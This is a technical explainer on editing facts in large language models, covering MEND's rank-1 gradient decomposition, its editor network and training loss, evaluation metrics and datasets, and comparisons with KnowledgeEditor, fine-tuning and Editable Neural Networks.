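# Editing facts in large language models with low-rank weight updates: MEND and its successors

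## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, stay fixed once training ends. The model can therefore keep giving answers that have become outdated since the training text was written, or that were wrong from the start.

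Model editing means changing a trained model's answer to one chosen input, and to rephrasings of that input, while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour the same. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this called MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). MEND trains small editor networks that take a single correction and output a change to the larger model's weights.

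Mitchell and colleagues use the British prime minister as their running example. A model from 2019 answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Theresa May", but in 2021 the correct answer was "Boris Johnson". After a good edit, the model answers "Boris Johnson" to both that question and "Who is the UK PM?", while its answer to "What team does Messi play for?" does not change. The first question is the edit input, $x_e$, and "Boris Johnson" is the edit label, $y_e$. The rephrasings, each with its own correct label, form what Mitchell and colleagues call the equivalence neighbourhood, $N(x_e, y_e)$. The Messi question is an unrelated input, $x_{loc}$.

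### Three requirements and two scores

An edit has reliability if the edited model outputs the edit label for the edit input. It has generality if the new answer carries over to rephrasings, and locality if answers to unrelated inputs hardly change. (Mitchell and colleagues add efficiency, meaning that the editor should need little time and memory.)

They fold reliability and generality into one number, edit success. Let $S$ be the set that holds the edit input with its label and every rephrasing with its label. Then

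$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x) = y]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of wordings in the set, and $\theta_e$ is the model's weights after the edit. The edited model assigns each possible answer $a$ a probability $p_{\theta_e}(a \mid x)$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the answer with the highest probability. $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Edit success is thus the share of wordings, including the original, for which the model's most probable answer is the desired one. The score for a test is the average edit success over its edits.

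A separate score, drawdown, measures locality as the loss of accuracy on other data after the edit. For models that continue a text instead of answering questions, drawdown is the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the tokens in a text.

In a Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) worked through three possible outcomes of an edit, using two wordings of the prime minister question and the question about Messi. If the model now answers "Boris Johnson" to both wordings and its Messi answer stays the same, edit success is 1 and drawdown is 0. If the answer changes only for the original wording, edit success falls to 0.5. If the model answers "Boris Johnson" to all three questions, edit success is still 1 but drawdown is also 1, so an edit has to be judged on both numbers.

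Very different results can also produce the same combined score. With one rephrasing per edit, an average of 0.5 could mean that every edit works on the exact wording but not on the rephrasing, or that half the edits work on both and half on neither. Later papers often report the two parts separately. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), for example, answering "Who is the president of Mexico?" with Claudia Sheinbaum counts towards reliability, and giving the same answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?" counts towards generality. *SCAN* (2026) keeps all three requirements and adds a fourth, general ability, which it checks with broad tests such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

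### Layers, gradients and changed predictions

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector of each token separately. The MLP is two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ between them. Leaving out constant terms,

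$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The first matrix usually maps the token's vector to a longer one, and the second maps the result back to the original length. MEND changes these two matrices in the last few blocks.

Training adjusts these matrices to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired output a low probability. For an edit, the loss is $L = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$. The gradient of $L$ with respect to a matrix $W$ is a matrix of the same shape, where each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient, $W \leftarrow W - \alpha \nabla_W L$, therefore lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this step on new examples, starting from a model that has finished its main training.

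Editing also needs a way to measure how far predictions have moved on inputs that should not change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities before the edit, $p$, and after it, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $c$, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gives Paris Saint-Germain a probability of 0.9 and Barcelona 0.1 as Messi's team, and an edit about the prime minister shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23. For true-or-false claims, the sum has two terms and is easy to compute. Open questions have too many possible answers to list, so Mitchell and colleagues compare next-token probabilities only at the tokens of the answer recorded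 in the dataset.

### Why fine-tuning on one example fails

The obvious way to make an edit is to fine-tune on the correction alone until the output changes, but the loss then covers only one string of text. Training can stop at any set of weights that produces the right answer to that string, regardless of the effect on other wordings of the question or on other facts. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that a prediction in most network architectures depends on all the parameters, so an update for one input can lower performance on others.

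De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured both kinds of failure on two small models, BERT (110 million weights), which judged claims true or false, and BART (139 million), which answered questions. They fine-tuned each model on one fact at a time for at most 100 steps and stopped as soon as the output changed.

| Model | Weights fine-tuned | New answer on edit input | New answer on generated rephrasings | Other answers kept |
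|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, claims | first layer | 100% | 42% | 99% |
| BERT, claims | all layers | 100% | 96% | 87% |
| BART, questions | first layer | 99% | 90% | 91% |
| BART, questions | all layers | 100% | 98% | 68% |

Fine-tuning one layer of BERT overfits, so the model gives the new verdict on the exact claim but fails on most rewordings. Fine-tuning all layers of BART makes the new answer generalise well, but also changes nearly a third of the answers to other questions. Fine-tuning one layer of BART looks best, but editing a single fact this way still changes about one in twelve other answers.

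Drawdown is a lenient test of locality on a weak model, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. BART, in the last row of the table, answered only 22% of the questions correctly to begin with. Its accuracy fell by just 4.5% of that original value, although 32% of its other answers had changed.

One remedy is to limit how far the weights may move. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, found that unconstrained fine-tuning on a set of changed facts left almost zero accuracy on the unchanged ones, and they capped how far each weight could move. But a small change to the weights can still alter many outputs. De Cao and colleagues found fairly direct evidence of this with their learned editor, KnowledgeEditor. Training it to keep the weights close to the original preserved fewer than half of the other answers on both tasks,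 while training it to keep the KL divergence small preserved about 98%. Another remedy is to mix the original training data into the fine-tuning. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this helps locality but still falls short on generality, and it requires access to the full training set for every edit.

Retraining would avoid these problems, but the effort and compute it requires make little sense for a handful of facts. Zhu and colleagues note that someone would first have to find and rewrite every passage in the training text that supports the old fact, then train a new model from scratch. Even then, the new model would probably be no more accurate on the corrected facts than on facts in general. A lookup table that overrides the model on listed questions takes little compute, but Sinitsin and colleagues object that it misses paraphrases.

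Fine-tuning may deserve a better reputation than it has, at least when there are many edits to make. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe that editing studies usually train on each fact until the model has memorised it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. They instead trained LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 1,000 question edits by cycling repeatedly through the whole set. For one common variant of fine-tuning, this raised reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% and generality from 67.2% to 91.8%. The approach doesn't help with a single edit, because there is no larger set to cycle through.

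### The test data

Three datasets supply the edits in the MEND experiments.

The first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017). Crowd workers wrote question templates for 120 kinds of fact in the database Wikidata, about ten for each, such as "What did x do for a living?" and "What is x's job?". De Cao and colleagues turned the dataset into an editing test with 244,173 training and 27,644 validation questions. Human rephrasings exist for only 30% of the dataset, so they made more by back-translation, in which software translates a question into German and back into English. This usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning. One edit input is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", and its rephrasing is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?"

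De Cao and colleagues kept only the rephrasings that the unedited model answered the same way as the original question, which probably makes generality look somewhat easier to achieve than it is. However, the editors they tested scored higher on human rephrasings than on machine-made ones, perhaps because back-translation sometimes garbles the question.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. The original dataset labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", but editing studies use a version with only two labels, "true" and "false".

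Mitchell and colleagues built the third set themselves for models that continue text. It has roughly 68,000 edit inputs, each a passage from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The edit label is a ten-token continuation generated by a small model, distilGPT-2. The "rephrasing" is the same passage with up to half of the text removed from the start, which is a much weaker test of generality than a reworded question.

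Unrelated inputs should resemble the model's original training data, because that is where damage would matter. Mitchell and colleagues measured drawdown for BART on other zsRE questions. For the larger T5 models, they used Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google Search), which those models had been fine-tuned on. For the larger GPT-style models, they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

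Many of the edit labels, the answers that edits are meant to produce, are deliberately false. One sample edit changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley, California, to Addis Ababa. A model might give the true answer without any edit, so the test uses a false answer that the model does not already give. If the model gives that answer afterward, the edit worked. The false answer should still be plausible, because real corrections replace a place with a place and a person with a person. For zsRE, De Cao and colleagues therefore used answers that a BART model ranked just below its first choice. Mitchell and colleagues also tested MEND on real errors with true labels and found that it performed reliably, which suggests that the invented edits are a fair substitute for real corrections.

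FEVER is an exception. De Cao and colleagues set the target of each edit to the opposite of the model's verdict, but Mitchell and colleagues chose true or false at random with equal probability. In about half of their FEVER edits, the target is therefore the verdict the model already gives, so an editor that did nothing would score around 0.5.

### MEND among other editors

Learned editors are a little older than MEND. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), Sinitsin and colleagues were the first to apply meta-learning (training a system so that it adapts well later) to editing, in 2020. They trained the model itself so that ordinary gradient steps would edit it cleanly. KnowledgeEditor followed in 2021 with a separate editor network, or hypernetwork, which leaves the model unchanged until an edit is made. MEND came out later that year, and Mitchell, Lin and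 colleagues presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2022. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sorts editing methods into three families: constrained fine-tuning together with learned editors such as MEND, direct rewriting of weights (such as ROME and MEMIT), and memories kept partly or wholly outside the model. The work it cites on the last two families all dates from 2022 or later. Reliability, generality and locality remain the standard tests for all three, although *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models respond almost identically to "is" and "is not".

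## How a gradient splits into two vectors, and why that makes the editor affordable

A MEND editor produces a weight change by starting from the gradient that a single step of fine-tuning would use, because this gradient shows which weights influence the answer and how strongly. The gradient is difficult to work with because of its size.

### The cost of taking in the whole gradient

The gradient for a $d \times d$ weight matrix has $d^2$ entries. Mitchell and colleagues put $d$ at about 10,000 for some models, which gives 100 million entries for one matrix. The simplest editor is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It needs one parameter for every pair of input and output, or $d^2 \times d^2 = d^4$ parameters if it outputs a full $d \times d$ matrix.

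An editor needs far fewer parameters if it outputs only a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. It then has $2d$ outputs and needs $d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$ parameters. Compressing the gradient into $r$ numbers first can reduce the total further. The compression takes $rd^2$ parameters, and expanding the $r$ numbers into the $2d$ outputs takes another $2dr$.

| Linear editor for one $d \times d$ matrix | Parameters | With $d$ = 10,000 |
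|---|---|---|
| Full matrix as output | $d^4$ | 10 quadrillion |
| Rank-1 matrix as output | $2d^3$ | 2 trillion |
| Rank-1 output, gradient first squeezed into $r$ numbers | $r(d^2 + 2d)$ | about 100 million times $r$ |

An editor with 2 trillion parameters would be about 180 times as large as the largest model in the MEND experiments, which has 11 billion weights, and it would edit only one matrix. The squeezed version has 10 billion parameters with $r = 100$. With $r = 1$ it has fewer, but it can only output multiples of one fixed weight change.

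### The gradient at one token

MEND avoids this problem because the gradient contains far less information than its size suggests. At a single token, a linear layer takes in a vector $u$ and outputs $z = Wu$. The vector $u$ is called the key because the layer can be viewed as a memory in which $u$ looks up an output. The output gradient $\delta$ has entries $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial z_i$, the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. The model already computes $u$ when it processes the text, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, produces $\delta$ as it works backward from the loss through the layers.

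The rest is the chain rule. Each output is $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} u_j$, so the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and it does so at the rate $u_j$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j$$

The terms with $k \neq i$ are zero, so the gradient with respect to the whole matrix is $\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$, which has rank 1.

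Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and let $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$. Then

$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column is zero because the weights in it multiplied an input of zero and so had no effect on the loss. The second row is the first row times −2. Five numbers determine all six entries here, which is only one fewer, but for a $d \times d$ matrix with $d$ = 10,000, it takes only 20,000 numbers to determine 100 million entries.

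In an edit, $u$ determines which inputs are affected and $\delta$ determines how their outputs change. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the layer's output for some other key $u'$ by $-\alpha\,(u \cdot u')\,\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the output for the original key changes by $(-0.25, 0.5)$, while the output for the key $(0, 0, 3)$ doesn't change, because that key is orthogonal to $u$. An editor that can rewrite both vectors can therefore adjust the reach of an edit as well as its content.

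In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) translated these vectors into words using the model's own decoding step. When they edited a small GPT-2 model to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the output gradients in the second MLP matrix corresponded to "Paris" at most layers. A gradient step shifts that matrix's output towards the new answer. In the first MLP matrix, the step adds or subtracts copies of the key, which changes how strongly the layer responds to similar keys later.

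None of this was new in 2021. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, used the two vectors to measure the size of each training example's gradient without ever building the matrix. The sum of the squared entries of $\delta u^\top$ equals the sum of squares of $\delta$ times the sum of squares of $u$. In the example above that is 1.25 × 5 = 6.25, the same as adding up the squares of the six entries. Goodfellow also suggested rescaling the output gradients and then multiplying them with the inputs again to get a modified gradient. MEND does something similar, with a trained network in place of the rescaling:

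$$(u, \delta) \;\mapsto\; (\tilde u, \tilde\delta), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

The editor takes $2d$ numbers as input and outputs $2d$ numbers. A full linear map of that size would have only $4d^2$ parameters, or 400 million for $d$ = 10,000, and the actual editor network is smaller.

Later editors have kept this step. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), which introduced the editor RLEdit, and *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) both describe it as learning a map from $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers instead of from $d^2$ to $d^2$. HiEdit also feeds the vectors for every candidate layer to another small network, which picks the layers to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies an editor adapted from MEND to models that process images as well as text. Some of these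 models have a third matrix in each MLP, which acts as a gate. The identity holds for that matrix too, as it does for any linear layer, but the editor changes only the other two.

### From one token to a whole text

A correction usually has more than one token, and the model applies the same matrix $W$ at each of them. The loss depends on $W$ through all these uses, so the contributions add up:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t u_t^\top$$

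where $n$ is the number of tokens. Each term has rank 1, so the sum has rank $n$ at most. Katz and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B with 100 edits. Outside the last layer, the rank of the gradient in the first MLP matrix equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time.

In the last layer, the gradient had rank 1 because Katz and colleagues computed the loss only from the prediction at the final token. No attention follows the last MLP, so its outputs at earlier tokens cannot affect that prediction, and their gradients are exactly zero. By the same reasoning, an edit label of ten tokens gives at most ten non-zero terms in the last MLP of a GPT-style model. This matters for MEND because it edits the last few blocks.

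The rank also overstates the gradient's complexity, because most of the terms are tiny. In GPT2-xl, Katz and colleagues found large output gradients mainly at the tokens that name the subject in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers. Most other tokens contributed almost nothing.

MEND does not add the terms up before editing. It passes each token's pair through the editor separately, gets one rank-1 change per token, and sums the results:

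$$\tilde\nabla_W = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde\delta_t \tilde u_t^\top$$

In MEND, each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the edit. Mitchell and colleagues put the rank of the whole edit at "order 10 or even 100", depending on the problem.

### Low rank in the gradient, the edit and the editor

The phrase "low rank" turns up in descriptions of MEND for three unrelated reasons.

The gradient has low rank without any approximation or choice of rank, because it follows from calculus that its rank is at most the number of tokens.

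The edit has low rank because MEND is designed to build it from one new pair of vectors per token. An editor could in principle output any matrix, but it would need the resources listed in the table above. LoRA adapters, which some later methods generate directly from text, also have low rank by design, but their designer chooses the rank independently of the number of tokens.

A full weight matrix in the editor, from $2d$ numbers to $2d$ numbers, would have $4d^2$ entries. To save parameters, MEND uses a low-rank matrix instead, the product of two thin matrices that together have $4dr$ entries for a rank of $r$. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) kept MEND's editor architecture and set this rank to 1,920. With $d$ = 10,000, the two matrices have about 77 million entries instead of 400 million.

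A rank of 1,920 is not low for a small model, though. In BERT, the vectors on the two sides of an MLP matrix have 768 and 3,072 entries, 3,840 in total. Two thin matrices of rank 1,920 have exactly as many entries as one full 3,840 × 3,840 matrix, so factoring saves no parameters. This may be why Mitchell and colleagues give the size of their editor in two ways that don't seem to match. In the text, the size grows in proportion to $d$, which is right when the rank stays fixed as models get larger, but in their comparison of variants on two small models, it grows with the square of the combined length of the two vectors.

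### Limits of the factorisation

Splitting the gradient loses no information, because multiplying each pair of vectors and adding the results gives back the exact gradient. The list of pairs also shows what each token contributed, which can't be recovered from the sum alone because many different lists add up to the same matrix.

The editor is more restricted in what it can do with the pairs. A correction with 15 tokens gives at most 15 rank-1 changes per matrix, however complicated the fact. The editor can point each new vector in any direction, but it changes each token's pair without access to the others. It still gets some context, because the attention parts of the model have already mixed information from other tokens into $u_t$ and $\delta_t$. When the keys of two tokens overlap, the change made for one also alters the output at the other, and a plain sum doesn't correct for this.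 The editor's training can make up for much of this interference in a single short edit, but the interference becomes a serious problem when hundreds of edits are summed.

The identity also applies only to the raw gradient. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which Katz and colleagues point out changes its rank. Adam can still train the editor network, but the editor has to start from the raw gradient.

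### KnowledgeEditor's mask over the gradient

KnowledgeEditor dealt with the same size problem in another way. De Cao and colleagues join the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer into one text. A recurrent network, which processes a text token by token in both directions, turns this into a single vector. From that vector, five small networks produce four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ and one number $\eta$ for each weight matrix. With the factors ordered to fit the shape of $W$, the weight change is

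$$\Delta W = s(\eta)\,\big(M \odot \nabla_W L + B\big), \qquad M = c\,\mathrm{softmax}(a)^\top, \qquad B = e\,\mathrm{softmax}(b)^\top$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1. $M$ is a rank-1 mask that scales the gradient, and $B$ is a rank-1 offset added to it. The function $s$ maps $\eta$ to a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. When the gate is near zero, the matrix barely changes. The number of parameters in the editor grows only linearly with the size of the edited model. De Cao and colleagues did not have to choose which layers to edit, because the editor learns this through the gates and masks during training. They tried leaving the gradient out, but that version learned far too slowly.

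A rank-1 mask can do less than it might seem. Multiplying a matrix by $M$ entry by entry scales each row by one number and each column by another. Suppose the row factors in the earlier example are $c = (2, 1)$ and the column factors are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The masked gradient is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is what one gets by scaling $\delta$ to $(1, -1)$ and $u$ to $(0.5, 0.6, 0)$ and multiplying them. Entries that were zero stay zero unless the offset fills them in. For a text with many tokens, the mask applies the same row and column factors to every token's pair, whereas MEND can change each pair differently. (The finished update can still have a rank well above 1, because the gradient under the mask does.)

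KnowledgeEditor worked well on small question-answering and fact-checking models but produced almost no successful edits on models with 2.7 billion weights or more. Mitchell and colleagues offer several hypotheses about the reasons, none of which they tested separately:

- The editor has to translate from text into weight changes, two very different kinds of object, and the best way to set this up may vary from problem to problem.
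- The network that produces the mask never takes in the gradient. The gradient enters only afterwards, when the mask multiplies it, so the mask can't respond to which weights matter for this particular edit.
- The mask and offset have rank 1 however much information the edit contains. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that this causes the poor results on Wikitext, where each edit label has ten tokens.

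The rank explanation fits the results on small models, where KnowledgeEditor did much worse on ten-token continuations than on short answers. But it doesn't explain why the method also failed on large T5 models, which had to learn short answers to questions.

Training probably played a part as well. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) kept KnowledgeEditor's architecture, including the rank-1 mask, but changed its training. De Cao and colleagues had trained the editor to make one update per fact, although in some tests they let it repeat the update until the answer changed. Hase and colleagues used the same kind of loop during training, so that the editor learned to reach the new answer through several small updates, and they used harder training data. On models of around 100 million weights, these changes markedly raised the share of successful edits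 and reduced the damage to other answers. Hase and colleagues did not try the new training on models with billions of weights, so it is unclear how much of the failure on those models came from the mask.

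## The editor network and how it is trained

MEND's editor network turns each token's key and output gradient into a new pair, whose product is that token's share of the weight change.

### One edit, step by step

An edit from the Wikitext set might give GPT-J, an open GPT-style model with 6 billion weights, a new ten-token continuation for a passage. To make the edit, MEND changes both MLP matrices in each of the model's last three blocks, six matrices in all. It does the same in BERT and the other GPT-style models. BART and T5 process the question in one stack of blocks and produce the answer in another. In these models, MEND changes both MLP matrices in the last two blocks of each stack, eight in all.

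The model first processes the passage and its new continuation in an ordinary forward pass. The code released for the method, *MEND* (Mitchell, 2022), attaches a small function to each of the six matrices to store the key $u$ of every token as it enters the matrix. The loss is the negative log-probability of the continuation, averaged over its ten tokens. Backpropagation then runs from the loss through the model, and another function stores $\delta$ for every token. Up to this point, an edit takes about as much computation as one step of fine-tuning.

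The stored vectors vary greatly in size between tokens, layers and edits, so the editor normalises them. For each entry in $u$ and $\delta$, it subtracts the average value seen in training and divides by the standard deviation. The code updates both statistics with every new token during training and leaves them fixed afterwards. It also drops any token whose key or output gradient is entirely zero. Otherwise, subtracting the average would make a zero gradient non-zero, and a token with no influence on the loss would contribute to the edit.

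The editor then joins the normalised vectors end to end into one vector $z_\ell$, where $\ell$ stands for the matrix being edited. In GPT-J, the MLP vectors have 4,096 entries on one side of a matrix and 16,384 on the other, so $z_\ell$ has 20,480. It passes through two residual blocks, which means that each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

$$h_\ell = z_\ell + \sigma\big(s^1_\ell \odot (U_1 V_1 z_\ell + b) + o^1_\ell\big)$$

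$$g(z_\ell) = h_\ell + \sigma\big(s^2_\ell \odot U_2 V_2 h_\ell + o^2_\ell\big)$$

The thin matrix $V_1$ compresses the 20,480 numbers to 1,920, and $U_1$ expands them again. (These matrices are unrelated to the key $u$.) The scales $s_\ell$ and offsets $o_\ell$ are vectors specific to one matrix of the edited model, and $b$ is a constant vector. The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a block can raise an entry of $z_\ell$ but never lower it. The editor can still lower entries of the final weight change, because each is a product of entries from the two new vectors, and raising one entry lowers the product if the other is negative.

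Joining the vectors lets the content of an edit affect which inputs it changes. In the earlier example with $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, a plain gradient step left the output for the key $(0, 0, 3)$ unchanged. We ignore normalisation and assume that the first block has learned to add 0.4 times the difference between the two entries of $\delta$ to the third entry of the key, and that the second block adds nothing. The difference is 1.5, so the new key is $(1, 2, 0.6)$, and with a step size of 0.1 the output for $(0, 0, 3)$ now changes by $(-0.09, 0.18)$. If $\delta$ had been $(0.5, 0.5)$, the key would not have changed. An editor that processed $u$ and $\delta$ in separate networks could not make the change to the key depend on $\delta$.

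Finally, the editor cuts $g(z_\ell)$ back into a new key $\tilde u_t$ and a new output gradient $\tilde\delta_t$ for each token $t$, multiplies them, adds up the tokens and subtracts the result from the weights:

$$\tilde W_\ell = W_\ell - \alpha_\ell \sum_{t} \tilde\delta_t \tilde u_t^\top$$

Each matrix has its own step size $\alpha_\ell$, which training adjusts along with the editor. Mitchell's code adds the scaled sum where the paper subtracts it. The difference is probably harmless, because the code allows the learned step size to become negative.

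All six changes come from the same forward and backward pass through the unedited model. Once they are applied, the change in an earlier block alters the keys that reach later blocks, so the later changes act on slightly different keys from those the editor processed. Tan and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning has the same flaw but still works, and that training more layers at once usually helps. MEND is also partly protected because its training loss is computed on the model with all the changes applied.

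### Sharing an editor between layers

MEND trains one editor for each matrix shape, shared by all matrices of that shape, because a separate editor for every matrix would be wasteful. The six edited matrices in GPT-J have two shapes, so they need only two editors. The first matrix of each MLP maps 4,096 numbers to 16,384, and the second maps 16,384 to 4,096. Each editor has a separate set of scales and offsets for each of the three blocks it serves, and these are the only parts that can adapt to a particular layer. In the code, matrices that share an editor also share the averages used for normalisation, so the scales and offsets have to make up for any differences in size between layers.

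The number of parameters follows from these shapes and the rank of 1,920, which is also the default in the code:

| Part of the editor for GPT-J | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One thin matrix | 20,480 × 1,920 | 39.3 million |
| One residual block | 2 thin matrices | 78.6 million |
| One editor | 2 blocks | 157.3 million |
| Editors for both shapes | 2 editors | 314.6 million |

Scales, offsets and constants add another 0.6 million parameters, for a total of about 315 million. That is 5% of the size of GPT-J and less than the 403 million weights in the six matrices that the editors change. Six separate editors would have about 944 million parameters.

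With the rank fixed, doubling the dimension of the model's vectors doubles the total, which is the $O(d)$ growth that Mitchell and colleagues give.

### Starting as the identity

Before training, every scale is 1, every offset and constant is 0, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are random, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zeros. The corrections in both blocks are therefore zero, and the editor outputs its input unchanged. Training starts from the product of the normalised vectors. Descriptions of MEND often call this starting point the fine-tuning gradient, which is nearly right, but normalisation has already shifted and rescaled the vectors. The initial update still carries information about which weights matter for the edit, which an editor with random output would have to learn from scratch.

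Setting all four matrices to zero would also give the identity, but training could then never begin, because the gradient for $U_1$ is proportional to the output of $V_1$ and the gradient for $V_1$ is proportional to $U_1$. At least one of them has to be non-zero. The standard ReLU would also block every gradient, because all its inputs are exactly zero at the start and its slope is set to zero there. Mitchell replaced it with a function that has the same values but passes gradients through at zero.

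### One training step

The editor learns to turn raw gradients into weight updates that generalise to rephrasings of an edit but have little effect on the model's outputs for unrelated inputs. Each training step uses an edit input $x_e$ with label $y_e$, a rephrasing $x_e'$ with label $y_e'$, and an unrelated input $x_{loc}$.

The editor first makes the edit from $x_e$ and $y_e$ as described above. The edited model, with weights $\tilde W$, then processes the other two inputs, which give two losses:

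$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y_e' \mid x_e'), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

The total loss is $L = 0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$. Backpropagation carries its gradient through the edited model to the changed matrices, and from there into the editor. Adam then adjusts the editor's parameters and the step sizes, but the model's original weights stay frozen throughout training. The edited model returns to those weights before the next training step, which begins with a new edit.

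The loss $L_e$ is computed on the rephrasing, not on the wording that produced the edit, so an edit that works only on that exact wording has a high loss. This trains the editor to make edits that carry over to other wordings. The effect is weaker on Wikitext, where the rephrasings are only shortened passages.

The weight of 0.1 strongly favours locality. The shift in the earlier Messi example, with a KL divergence of about 0.23, adds as much to the total loss as assigning a probability of only 10% to the right answer to the rephrasing. Tan and colleagues describe the same setting as a locality weight of 10, and lowered that weight to 1 when they retrained MEND for large batches of edits.

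By default, the code uses one edit and one unrelated input per step. To train on five edits at a time, Mitchell and colleagues use six examples, so one unrelated input still has to represent everything that should stay the same. The source of the unrelated inputs depends on the task. For question answering, they come from Natural Questions during training according to the instructions that accompany the code, but the code draws them from zsRE and uses Natural Questions only for validation. If the published experiments ran this way, the drawdown scores for T5 are a somewhat stricter test than they seem, because they measure locality on a kind of question that the editor was never trained to protect.

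Training stops when the validation loss has not fallen for 20,000 steps. The learning rate is 10⁻⁶ for the editor and 10⁻⁴ for the step sizes.

MEND needs no higher-order gradients (gradients of gradients). The loss depends on $u$ and $\delta$, which depend on the original weights, but those weights never change. The code therefore treats the stored $u$ and $\delta$ as fixed data and does not compute how they would vary with the weights.

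### Training the model itself to be editable

Sinitsin and colleagues' method trains the model's own weights so that ordinary gradient steps can edit them. This training requires gradients of gradients. Mitchell and colleagues call the method ENN, after the title *Editable Neural Networks*.

Sinitsin and colleagues define a quantity $l_e$ that is zero or less once the desired answer is the model's first choice:

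$$l_e(\theta) = \max_{y}\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{ref} \mid x)$$

Here $y_{ref}$ is the desired answer. An edit repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla l_e(\theta)$ until $l_e \leq 0$ or until it has used up $k$ steps. Calling the resulting weights $\hat\theta$, training minimises

$$L_{base}(\theta) + c_{edit}\,\max\big(0,\, l_e(\hat\theta)\big) + c_{loc}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\hat\theta}\big)$$

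The first term is the model's normal training loss, the second penalises edits that have not succeeded within $k$ steps, and the third penalises changed predictions on other inputs. MEND's loss has terms much like the last two, but it does not need the first because MEND never changes the original model.

This works well on small networks. Sinitsin and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested it with 1,000 separate edits. Preparing the model for editing cut the drawdown per edit from 1.77% to 0.86%, while its error rate before any edit stayed at 6.3%. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual. In a small transformer for German-to-English translation, the preparation cut the loss of translation quality per edit by more than half.

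They also found the choice of training edits matters. In one test, they corrected real mistakes on photographs that are unusually hard to classify. A model trained on edits to random labels lost 0.31% accuracy per edit, while one trained on edits to labels about as plausible as the true answers lost 0.15%. This supports De Cao and colleagues' use of plausible false answers.

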